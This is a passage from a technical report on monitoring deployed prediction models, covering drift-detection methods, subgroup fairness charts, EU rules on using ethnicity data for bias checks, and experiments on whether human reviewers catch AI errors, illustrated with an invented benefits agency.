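The kind of drift also determines the remedy. In one of Oda's experiments, the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed, and retraining raised the model's accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. In another, only the inputs changed, and retraining with 2,000 labels improved accuracy by just 0.2 points. At 20 labels a week, the benefits agency would have needed almost two years of investigations to collect the labels for that gain.

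Oda's monitor uses labels and inputs together to distinguish the two types of change. In 40 runs, it raised no false alarms, detected every change and identified its type correctly, with a delay of 500 to 1,650 cases. Most of the runs used simple artificial streams, and with only 40 runs the true false alarm rate could be as high as 9%. The monitor can also report that old and new cases overlap too little to compare.

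### Estimating errors without labels

Other methods use unlabelled cases to estimate whether the model's performance has declined. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called D3M. It trains a model that can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions, all plausible given the training data. Before launch, D3M records how strongly these versions disagree with the main prediction on ordinary cases. After launch, it repeats the measurement on each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high.

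With a permitted false alarm rate of 10% and batches of 50 cases, D3M detected a decline in 69% of tests on heart disease data from different hospitals, 74% on a new set of photographs and 99% on tissue slides from different hospitals. With batches of ten, the detection rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small batches give noisy results. On hospital records, D3M raised few false alarms in years when a model's performance barely changed. It also detected the decline when the researchers applied a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 to other age groups. D3M does not need the training data after launch, which helps an agency that should not keep copies of old claims indefinitely.

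Gradual change needs a different method because each month looks much like the one before. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents one called IUPM. It matches each new case to similar cases from the previous period, and repeats this period by period until it reaches cases with known labels. It then passes those labels forward along the chain, assuming that similar cases in neighbouring periods have similar outcomes. The possible error grows with every link.

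Koebler and colleagues tested IUPM on American yearbook portraits, using a model trained on photographs from 1930 to 1934 to classify students as male or female. The model's accuracy held up until 1966 and then dropped sharply, probably in part because young men began wearing long hair. IUPM was the only label-free method in the test that followed the drop. On digits rotated a little further at each step, its accuracy estimates were off by 9.9 points on average, compared with 22 to 63 points for the other methods.

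In a test that looked easier, with rotating clusters of data points, however, IUPM was wrong by about 29 points. Koebler and colleagues reduced this error to about three points by having the method request true labels whenever its uncertainty rose too high. It requested labels at 15 of the 100 steps, each time for half of the cases. These requests may be the most useful part of the method for a benefits agency, since they show when investigators should look at more claims.

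A third approach keeps the alarm rule of supervised risk monitoring but replaces each true error with a stand-in. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own uncertainty, counting a prediction as a probable error if the model gives it low confidence. The guarantee against false alarms then also requires that the stand-in not mistake many more correct predictions for errors than it did before launch, unless it also misses enough real errors to compensate. Without labels, the agency can't check whether this is still true.

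If the new earnings limit changes who is eligible but the claims look the same as before, none of the three approaches can detect the change, however much they are improved. Anything calculated from the claims and the model, including disagreement, similarity and confidence, will also look the same, so only labels can reveal the change.

### Correcting machine-made labels with a few true ones

If labels are necessary but expensive, the agency can use a few of them to correct many cheap ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the cases nobody has investigated. The method then measures how far that model's labels are off on the cases with true labels and subtracts that error.

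Suppose the second model labels all the claims in a month, and the flagging model is wrong on 12% of them according to those labels. Investigators also check 100 random claims. They find that the flagging model is wrong on 16, but it is wrong on only ten according to the second model's labels. The machine-made labels therefore understate the error rate by six percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12% + 6 points = 18%.

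On average, the correction removes the second model's bias, however bad that model is. A bad model only makes the estimate less precise. Relying on this is much safer than relying on the assumptions behind label-free methods, but it works only if investigators choose the cases at random. If they checked only claims the agency had paid, the correction would be right for those claims but might be wrong for refused ones.

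In tests with one true label for every 15 unlabelled cases, the method of Zhang and colleagues raised alarms modestly sooner than supervised monitoring, which uses only the true labels. In one test, images gradually became noisier, and the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Zhang's method raised an alarm at about step 760, and supervised monitoring at about step 800. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Zhang's method raised an alarm at about step 500, and supervised monitoring at about step 530.

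The machine-made labels cut the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. A stronger labelling model helped more. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small model. Most of these tests allowed a false alarm rate of 25%, which is high for a system whose alarms interrupt payments. The method also averages errors since launch, so it has the same difficulty detecting late drift as supervised monitoring.

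### When a decision hides or changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome used to check it. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that predicts which patients will develop septic shock. Doctors give antibiotics to the patients it flags, and many of them recover. If the hospital then compares the predictions with what happened, the patients who recovered because of the treatment look like false positives.

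The hospital could score only untreated patients, whose outcomes the warning did not affect. But these are mostly people with low predicted risk, and who goes untreated changes as doctors come to trust the system. According to Feng and colleagues, this can cause false alarms or delay true ones. They show that monitoring untreated patients remains valid if it compares patients with the same predicted risk, instead of tracking one overall error rate, and if one of two conditions holds:

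- among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded facts, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment;
- the decision is related to it, but the resulting bias stays the same over time, so it cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another.

Growing trust can break the second condition. It also reduces the evidence, because a hospital that treats every high-risk patient has no untreated ones to learn from. In simulations, Feng and colleagues explored how over-trust in a model may delay detecting a decline in its performance. They also applied their chart to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they kept retraining remained well calibrated.

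Refusing a benefit doesn't change whether the claimant is entitled to it, but it usually keeps the agency from finding out. Caseworkers' overrides can reveal some of these hidden errors, but the number of overrides also depends on how much caseworkers trust the model. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 people a week and caseworkers catch half of them, making ten overrides. A year later the model wrongly flags 40 a week, but caseworkers have come to rely on it and catch only a quarter. They still make ten overrides a week, so a chart of overrides stays flat even though the number of people wrongly refused each week has tripled, from ten to 30.

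The agency can prevent this by drawing a random sample of flags before any caseworker sees them and investigating each one fully, whatever the caseworker later decides. It can then measure the model's performance separately from that of the caseworkers.

### Settings for the benefits agency

A sample of this kind should be the basis of the agency's monitoring, and its size matters more than the choice of method. Before launch, 26% of the agency's 216 weekly flags were wrong. Suppose the figure rises to 36%. The betting method from earlier in this section, tuned to a rise of this size, would typically need about this long to detect it:

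| Permitted false alarm rate | 20 flags checked a week | 40 a week | 80 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| 5% | 6.2 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 1% | 9.5 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Real delays would be longer, because the figures assume that the agency knows the earlier rate exactly, gets its labels at once and starts the test when the change begins. But the comparison is still useful. Going from 20 checks to 80 while tightening the false alarm rate from 25% to 1% makes detection slightly faster, so an agency that can afford the investigators can reduce false alarms without slowing detection.

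The stakes should determine how much the agency spends on this and what it does with an alarm. Three of its systems might have these settings, which are illustrative:

| | Sorting incoming post | Flagging new claims | Flagging existing payments to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | High | Falls as the claimant waits | Low once she loses her home |
| Rights impact | Low, except for appeals | High | High |
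| Tolerance | 5 points worse than before launch | 2 points worse, with a fixed ceiling | Fixed ceiling only |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of cases labelled | Under 1% | About 20% of flags | At least half of flags |
| Response to an alarm | Inquiry within a month | Immediate inquiry, with a second check before any refusal | Automatic pause, then inquiry |

Irreversibility mainly affects which false alarm rate the agency accepts, what share of cases it labels and how it responds to an alarm. If a late alarm means that people lose their homes, the agency should accept more false alarms to get true ones earlier, and it should pause the system before it knows the cause. How many false alarms it can accept depends on the consequences of a pause. When existing payments are under review, a pause means that people keep receiving money while the agency checks their records. In the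 earlier example, pausing was cheaper even when the model was working normally. A pause that left new claimants without money would do the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, so the agency has to arrange an alternative beforehand, such as provisional payment.

Rights impact mainly affects the tolerance. A tolerance relative to the launch figure allows a model that started badly to stay bad. A claimant's entitlement does not depend on how often the model was wrong in its first month, so decisions about rights need a fixed ceiling as well, for example that no more than 30% of flags may be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method works with a fixed limit. Such a limit also needs no baseline margin, which helps if the agency has few labelled cases from before launch. The agency should still correct every wrong refusal that its investigators find, even when the model stays under the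 ceiling.

An alarm from an input test or a label-free method should lead investigators to check more cases, because it can't show whether anyone has suffered harm, whereas an alarm based on true labels can justify a pause. The agency should continue its random checks even when no other monitor raises an alarm, since a change in the law may not show up in the claims. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools for drift and performance are more mature than those for responsible use, so the agency can probably get the software for most of this, but it will have to hire the investigators itself. At 40 flags a week, only about ten would concern group B, too few to show quickly whether the model has become worse for that group alone.

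## Monitoring for group bias: methods and simulations

Suppose that 50 of the invented agency's 1,000 weekly claims come from a small ethnic minority, and that the model is wrong on 10% of claims from every group. Its error rate then doubles to 20% for the minority and stays the same for everyone else. The model makes five more errors a week, and its overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.5%.

A monitor that tracks only the average would probably miss this. With a tolerance of two points, the model could be wrong on half of the minority's claims before the average reached the limit. The same can happen to larger groups. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts incomes. When pay rises for women under 36 in the private sector, who make up about 10% of the data, the model becomes much less accurate for them,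 but its overall accuracy hardly changes.

### How many labelled cases a group needs

The obvious remedy is to measure the error rate for each group separately, but this takes enough labelled cases from each one. To compare a group's error rate before a change (p₁) with its rate afterwards (p₂), the agency needs about this many labelled cases from each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

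The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. For a rise from 10% to 20%, n is about 200. If the agency already has its labelled cases from before the change, it then has to wait this long:

| Rise in the minority's error rate | Labelled cases from each period | Wait if every case is labelled | Wait if one in ten is labelled |
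|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 4 weeks | 9 months |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 14 weeks | 2.6 years |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 1.5 years | nearly 15 years |

The same doubling would raise the overall average from 10% to 10.5%. Detecting that rise would take about 58,000 labelled cases from each period, or more than a year of claims even if the agency labelled every one.

Some errors take longer to count because they can happen only to some claimants. A false negative can occur only when the claimant is ineligible. If 20% of the minority's claims are ineligible, there are only ten such claims a week. Collecting 200 of them would take 20 weeks if every claim were labelled, and almost four years if one in ten were.

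The agency could detect the doubling in four weeks instead of nine months without hiring anyone. Labeling one claim in ten takes 100 investigations a week, and investigators could use these to check all 50 of the minority's claims and 50 of the other 950. They would have to weight the results to get a correct overall rate. They would also be investigating every claimant from one ethnic minority, and those claimants might well resent it even if the purpose was to protect them.

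### Combinations of traits

Dividing the minority by sex and three age bands leaves about eight claimants a week in each subgroup. With labels for one claimant in ten, the agency would need 4.6 years to detect a doubling of the error rate in one subgroup.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured this problem using artificial patients. They built an audit for medical risk models and tested it on 16 simulated diseases, with 12,000 patients each. Their main measure is the larger of two gaps between groups, in the true positive rate (the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags) or in the false positive rate. For each way of dividing the patients, they calculated the smallest gap they could expect to detect, based on the number of sick patients in the smallest group:

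| Patients divided by | Sick patients in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Measured gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 15 points | 3 points | 0 of 16 |
| Insurance | 39 | 29 points | 51 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 33 points | 11 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 60 points | 27 points | 11 of 16 |
| Race and insurance | 3 | 102 points | 70 points | Not tested |

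The audit could not reliably have detected an 11-point gap between age groups, so its result for age does not show that the model treated all ages alike. For race and insurance combined, the smallest detectable gap is larger than any possible gap. These limits are rough, and the audit found significant racial gaps below its 60-point limit, presumably because the test also used the larger groups. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the number of cases and the smallest detectable gap beside every result, so that readers can tell whether there was no gap or too few people to detect one.

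Very small groups can also show gaps in measured error rates when their true rates are the same. Suppose ten groups of 50 claimants all have a true error rate of 10%. In a typical week, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 13 percentage points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports an extreme case from a data set on American defendants, where the test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model had a gap of 100 points, which fell to 30 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people. Leaving out small groups makes the measure steadier, but then nobody is monitoring what happens to their members. For these groups, investigating individual complaints may be more useful than any statistic.

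### Searching for groups that nobody listed

An agency that monitors sex, age and ethnicity will not notice a problem that affects only young women with two part-time jobs. DriftInspector, the method that Giobergia and colleagues developed, searches for such groups automatically:

1. Before launch, list every combination of recorded traits that covers at least 1% of the training cases.
2. Measure the model's accuracy for each combination during a reference period.
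3. Repeat the measurement on recent cases as their labels arrive.
4. Divide each change in accuracy by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error), and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 5 for any combination.

For a data set on the incomes of 48,842 people, the list had 192,099 combinations. Giobergia and colleagues picked one at random, changed the correct answers for some of its members and checked whether the method detected the change. Over many repetitions, it missed 15% of the changes and raised false alarms in 1.6% of runs without a change. Of two methods that monitor only overall accuracy, DDM missed 25% of the changes and ADWIN missed 45%. The advantage came from changes that affected small groups, since all the methods they compared were nearly perfect when a change affected 10% of people or more.

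An investigator still has to interpret an alarm from the search. In a test on photographs of faces, the researchers blurred images of young people with wavy hair, big lips and lipstick. The method ranked this group only 17th, behind many narrower versions of it, such as those who also had an oval face. An investigator would have to work out that these were all one problem. The method also needs many labels. Each period in the income test contained about 4,000 labelled people. At 100 labels a week, the benefits agency would need 40 weeks to collect that many.

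### Testing many groups at once

Searching so many groups requires a strict alarm rule. At an ordinary false alarm rate of 5% per group, 192,099 tests would produce about 9,600 false reports each time they were run. Reporting only changes of more than five standard errors lowers the chance of a false alarm to less than one in a million per group, and the expected number of false reports to about 0.1.

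The strict rule makes detection slower. Detecting the doubling from 10% to 20% would require about 850 cases from each period instead of 200. The agency would wait 17 weeks if every case were labelled and more than three years if only one in ten were. If it instead named ten groups in advance and divided the 5% among them, it would need about 330 cases from each group.

Roy and colleagues ran 240 tests, one for each pairing of 15 traits with 16 diseases, and used a milder rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest evidence and sets a limit for each rank, from 5%/240 for the strongest to 5% for the weakest. On average, at most about 5% of the reported gaps should then be false. That is reasonable for a yearly audit, where someone follows up each finding, but an alarm that automatically stops payments needs a stricter rule.

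A benefits agency could set a separate alarm for each group on a short list chosen before launch, and also search in the background for groups the system may be treating unfairly. When the search flagged a group, investigators would collect new cases from that group alone, because retesting the cases that raised the suspicion would prove nothing. 200 new cases could be enough, since they would be used to test only one group.

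### Charts on fairness gaps

Software for tracking fairness gaps already exists. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that lets users write their own fairness rule, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups, and plots the figures as decisions come in. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update their estimate of a system's fairness after every decision, without knowing how the system works. One type has an anytime-valid margin of error, meaning that the guarantee covers all the estimates together, however often they are checked. An agency needs this if it looks at the results every week. The other type has a weaker guarantee that covers each estimate only on its own.

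According to Narla, Amazon's monitoring service judges each period of data separately. A CUSUM chart instead adds up small excesses across periods. Narla tested one on fairness gaps in data on defendants, incomes, loans, health care and education. Every model had already been corrected by setting different cut-off scores for different groups. The chart tracked the gap between groups in the share of people who received a positive prediction. At each step it added any excess over 11 percentage points (a conventional limit of 10 plus an allowance of 1) to a running total, and it raised an alarm when the total passed 10.

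Narla then simulated a decline in which the gap moved steadily 60% of the way back to its size before the correction. For one model of law students' exam results, for example, the gap would widen from 3 points to 22. There were 21 pairs of a model and a field:

- The chart flagged nine within two steps of launch, because the correction had never brought their gaps below ten points.
- It flagged five during the simulated shift, after seven or eight steps.
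- It never flagged the other seven.

The nine early alarms are the most useful result because they concern gaps that existed before any simulated shift. Some came from a real fault in two models, whose cut-off scores suited their training data but worked badly on new people. Choosing the scores on separate data brought both gaps below four points. At least one alarm came from tiny groups, since excluding them reduced the gap from 37 points to 8.

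The other results reflect the simulation's design more than the chart's performance. All five later alarms came from the same data on law students. In six of the seven pairs with no alarm, the simulated gap never reached ten points, so the chart had nothing to detect. For the two models of farm loans, the correction had widened the gap, so a shift back towards the original value would have narrowed it.

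A simulated shift can show whether a chart reacts to a change of known size, and how quickly, but not how often fairness gaps widen in real use, by how much or in which fields, because the researcher sets these in the simulation. Narla makes the same point and calls for tests on data from deployed systems.

### False alarms and missed shifts in KAISEN

Roy and colleagues tested a similar chart on more realistic, noisy data. It compared patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, with commercially insured patients. Each step covered 1,200 patients. From the 20th step on, the researchers made the model increasingly miss sick patients in the disadvantaged group. They ran 48 simulations, using three randomly generated sets of patients for each disease, and tried three alarm limits:

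| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1.5 steps (1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 2.5 steps (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 |
| High | 38 of 48 | 2.9 steps (3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 |

With the medium limit, errors varied widely across the three random sets of patients. All 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The chart set its limit from the noise in the first eight steps, and in the set with the noisiest start, the limit was so high that the chart missed many real shifts. The high limit cut false alarms by four-fifths and missed only three more shifts than the low one, but with errors this uneven, those totals may not show that it is the best choice.

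An agency that copies its alarm limit from another agency, or from its own quieter years, could make either mistake. Three random sets are enough to make copying a limit look risky, but too few to show how common these mistakes would be.

These delays are also optimistic for small groups. The disadvantaged patients made up about 30% of the total, or 360 in each step, and every case had a label. At 100 labels a week, the benefits agency would need 30 weeks to label 3,000 claims, and only about 150 of them would concern the 5% minority.

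After an alarm, the agency has to find the cause. The KAISEN audit includes a diagnostic meant to show whether a gap comes from the model or from unreliable labels. It was correct in all 144 standard tests. In another 48 tests, the researchers used misleading inputs to cause a gap but ran the diagnostic on unrelated ones. It never identified the cause, and in 36 of them it reported no important disparity.

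### When an outcome becomes more common in one group

Some fairness gaps change even when the model makes errors at exactly the same rates as before. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied label shift that affects one group more than another, such as a rise in ineligibility in group B alone. They prove that the true and false positive rates stay fixed, so the gaps in those rates do too. The share of people flagged does change:

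share flagged = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate,

where p is the share of ineligible claims in the group. Suppose p rises from 20% to 30% in group B of the earlier table and stays at 20% in group A:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 15% | 10 points | 10 points |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 0 points |
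| Share of claims flagged | 20% | 28% | 34.5% | 8 points | 14.5 points |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 57% | 70% | 23 points | 10 points |

The gap in flags nearly doubles, while the gap in correct flags shrinks by more than half. A chart of the first gap would probably raise an alarm, and a chart of the second would make the system look fairer than before. The number of eligible people wrongly flagged in group B falls slightly, from 24 a week to 21, because fewer eligible people apply.

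Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a model better than guessing cannot flag both groups at equal rates both before and after such a change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. An agency that promises equal flag rates will therefore have to keep adjusting its cut-off scores.

The gap in flags is therefore a poor sole basis for an alarm, although it is the easiest gap to monitor because it needs no labels. If it widens, investigators should check whether the false positive rates have changed too. If they have, a change in the rate of ineligibility can't be the whole explanation. For example, the newly ineligible people may have a type of income that the model has rarely processed. Asiaee and Aryan's method can estimate the new gaps from unlabelled claims, but it assumes that ineligible claims still look as they did before, which the agency can't confirm without labels.

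### Why a gap need not mean unfair treatment

A stable gap in error rates does not prove unfair treatment either. Suppose the model wrongly flags 3% of eligible people with steady earnings and 23% of those with irregular earnings, regardless of their group. If 10% of eligible claimants in group A and 60% in group B have irregular earnings, the false positive rates are 5% and 15%, the same as in the table. The model treats people with the same earnings pattern alike, but it makes more errors on irregular earnings, which are more common in group B.

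Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. They suggest adding a weighted comparison. If the agency reweights group B's claimants so that 10% have irregular earnings, as in group A, their false positive rate falls to 5% and the gap disappears.

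The right comparison depends on why the groups differ. If claims with the same recorded facts are equally likely to be ineligible in both groups, the agency should compare people with similar records. If ineligible claims look alike in both groups but are more common in one, it should compare people with the same true outcome. The error rates should then match, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. The data alone may not show which explanation is right, so the agency has to state which one it assumes.

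Weighting can also explain away too much of the difference between groups. Perhaps group B's earnings look irregular because the agency's form has no proper place for casual work. Even with a good explanation, 15% of group B's eligible claimants are still wrongly flagged and may lose money they are legally entitled to. The comparison does change the remedy, though. The agency should improve how it handles irregular earnings for everyone instead of setting a separate cut-off score for group B.

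Equal performance can be misleading too. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used American health algorithm that treated patients' predicted costs as a measure of medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so they received lower scores than white patients who were equally ill. A monitor that compared the predictions with actual costs would have used the same flawed measure. Pfohl and colleagues warn that biased data can invalidate such comparisons unless the analyst knows how the bias arose.

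A gap can also close because everyone is treated worse. In Narla's data on consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income group as for the highest. After the correction, the two rates were almost equal, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. Only 20% defaulted. The correction had also changed what the model optimised, which may explain part of the rise. A chart of the gap would have shown only the improvement, so an agency should also set a ceiling on each group's error rate.

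### Access to data about race and health

An agency can make these comparisons only if it knows who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. Although the law is meant to protect people in these groups, it might prevent an agency from checking for discrimination against them.

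The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) loosened this restriction by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may now use such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must meet six conditions:

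- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- they limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
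- their records explain why using the data was necessary.

The EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a strict necessity test, a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports.

An agency that monitors for drift has a good argument under the first condition, since synthetic records based on last year's claimants cannot show what changed last month. The ban on sharing is harder to work with, because it prevents agencies that use the same model from sending their claimants' ethnic data to the provider to pool their cases. Each agency could instead count the errors by group and share only the totals, although totals for very small groups might still identify someone.

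Deletion could also be a problem, because Article 4a seems to be written for an organisation that finds a bias, corrects it and finishes, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. An agency that keeps only old totals can still draw its chart, but it can't test the earlier data for a combination of traits that nobody had thought to check.

The new permission also creates no duty to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty once the postponed rules begin to apply in December 2027. But the benefits agency, as deployer, is the one that learns which refusals were wrong, and the law allows but does not require it to compare those refusals by ethnicity.

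Even with permission, the agency still has to collect the information. If only half of the minority's claimants state their ethnicity, the four-week wait becomes eight weeks and the nine-month wait becomes a year and a half. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. Guessing ethnicity from a postcode or a name avoids asking, but it makes a change in the error rate harder to detect. If only half of the people in the guessed group belong to the minority, a doubling of the minority's error rate from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 10% to 15%, and the agency needs 680 labelled cases from each period instead of 200.

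## Experiments on human reviewers: whether a person in the process catches errors

Canada requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. These rules help only if reviewers notice when the system is wrong. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people cannot do this. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote his remedy, which is to make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard.

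Experiments can test Green's claim because researchers know the right answers and choose who sees wrong advice. Reviewers may accept wrong advice (automation bias) or reject correct advice (algorithm aversion). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so both errors count as failures.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

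The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

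One group chose without help. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third group received recommendations from an AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

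Even when an AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. Their independence reduced the effect of the discriminatory advice without eliminating it, and reduced the effect of the fair advice just as much. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

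### Wrong advice to caseworkers and clinicians

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment closer to the work of a benefits office. They gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food stamps. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply, so they normally advise clients rather than decide claims. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers set at between 53% and 100%.

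The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, and caseworkers with the best chatbots answered 76% correctly. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers missed questions they could probably have answered correctly alone.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. The best chatbots were right at least 96% of the time, so caseworkers who had copied them would have scored about 20 points higher. The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04, and they did not agree with good chatbots significantly more often than with bad ones. This is another reason not to rely on override counts to detect drift.

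Experiments outside benefits offices have found effects of very different sizes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. Pathologists took part in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public.

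| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, six invented patients each | Errors in three of the six recommendations, or in none | Diagnostic score 14 points lower |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms each | Wrong or correct suggestions | Accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones |
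| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Pathologists, 560 estimates with AI advice | Own estimate before and after the advice | Changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 7% of estimates |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Cadets and members of the public, identification task | Own answer before and after the advice | Switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials (cadets) and 9% (public) |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists, 5,264 diagnoses with AI advice | Diagnosis with and without AI | The advice was wrong 120 times, and adopting it did harm 12 times |

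The percentages for estimates and trials look small partly because they include cases where the advice was right. In the lung trial, when the advice was wrong, pathologists adopted the error to harmful effect in 12 of 120 cases, or 10%.

The radiologists did much worse, but Dratsch and colleagues gave them a harder test. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the lung trial only 2.3% of the advice was wrong, which is closer to what a reviewer would see from a good system. The lung trial's result is encouraging for specialists who can examine the evidence themselves, but a caseworker who has only the claim form and the model's score is in a weaker position to catch errors.

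### Why reviewers let errors through

People often defer more to a system as it improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for a target letter while a mock model drew boxes around likely matches. The more accurate the model was, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped checking what was inside.

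Reviewers who doubt a recommendation do not always reject it, either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. So an agency learns little about oversight by asking caseworkers whether they trust the model. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall.

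Reviewers may also accept advice more readily when it fits a prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this "selective adherence" in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In one experiment they followed advice more when it matched a stereotype, but the effect did not appear among civil servants tested soon after a scandal over childcare benefits. In the later experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI advice as without it. Prejudice is therefore a reason to monitor reviewers' decisions by group, whether or not the reviewers use AI.

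When errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists and airport security staff. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though they knew the proportion. Epping and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias towards answering "no", so rest breaks alone would probably not remove it, though tiredness may add to the problem.

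The evidence on tiredness is limited. The caseworkers in Los Angeles spent less time on each question as the test went on, but their accuracy changed only slightly. Time pressure had a clearer effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where it made pathologists' errors larger but did not change how often they switched to a wrong answer.

### Twenty errors in 1,000 cases

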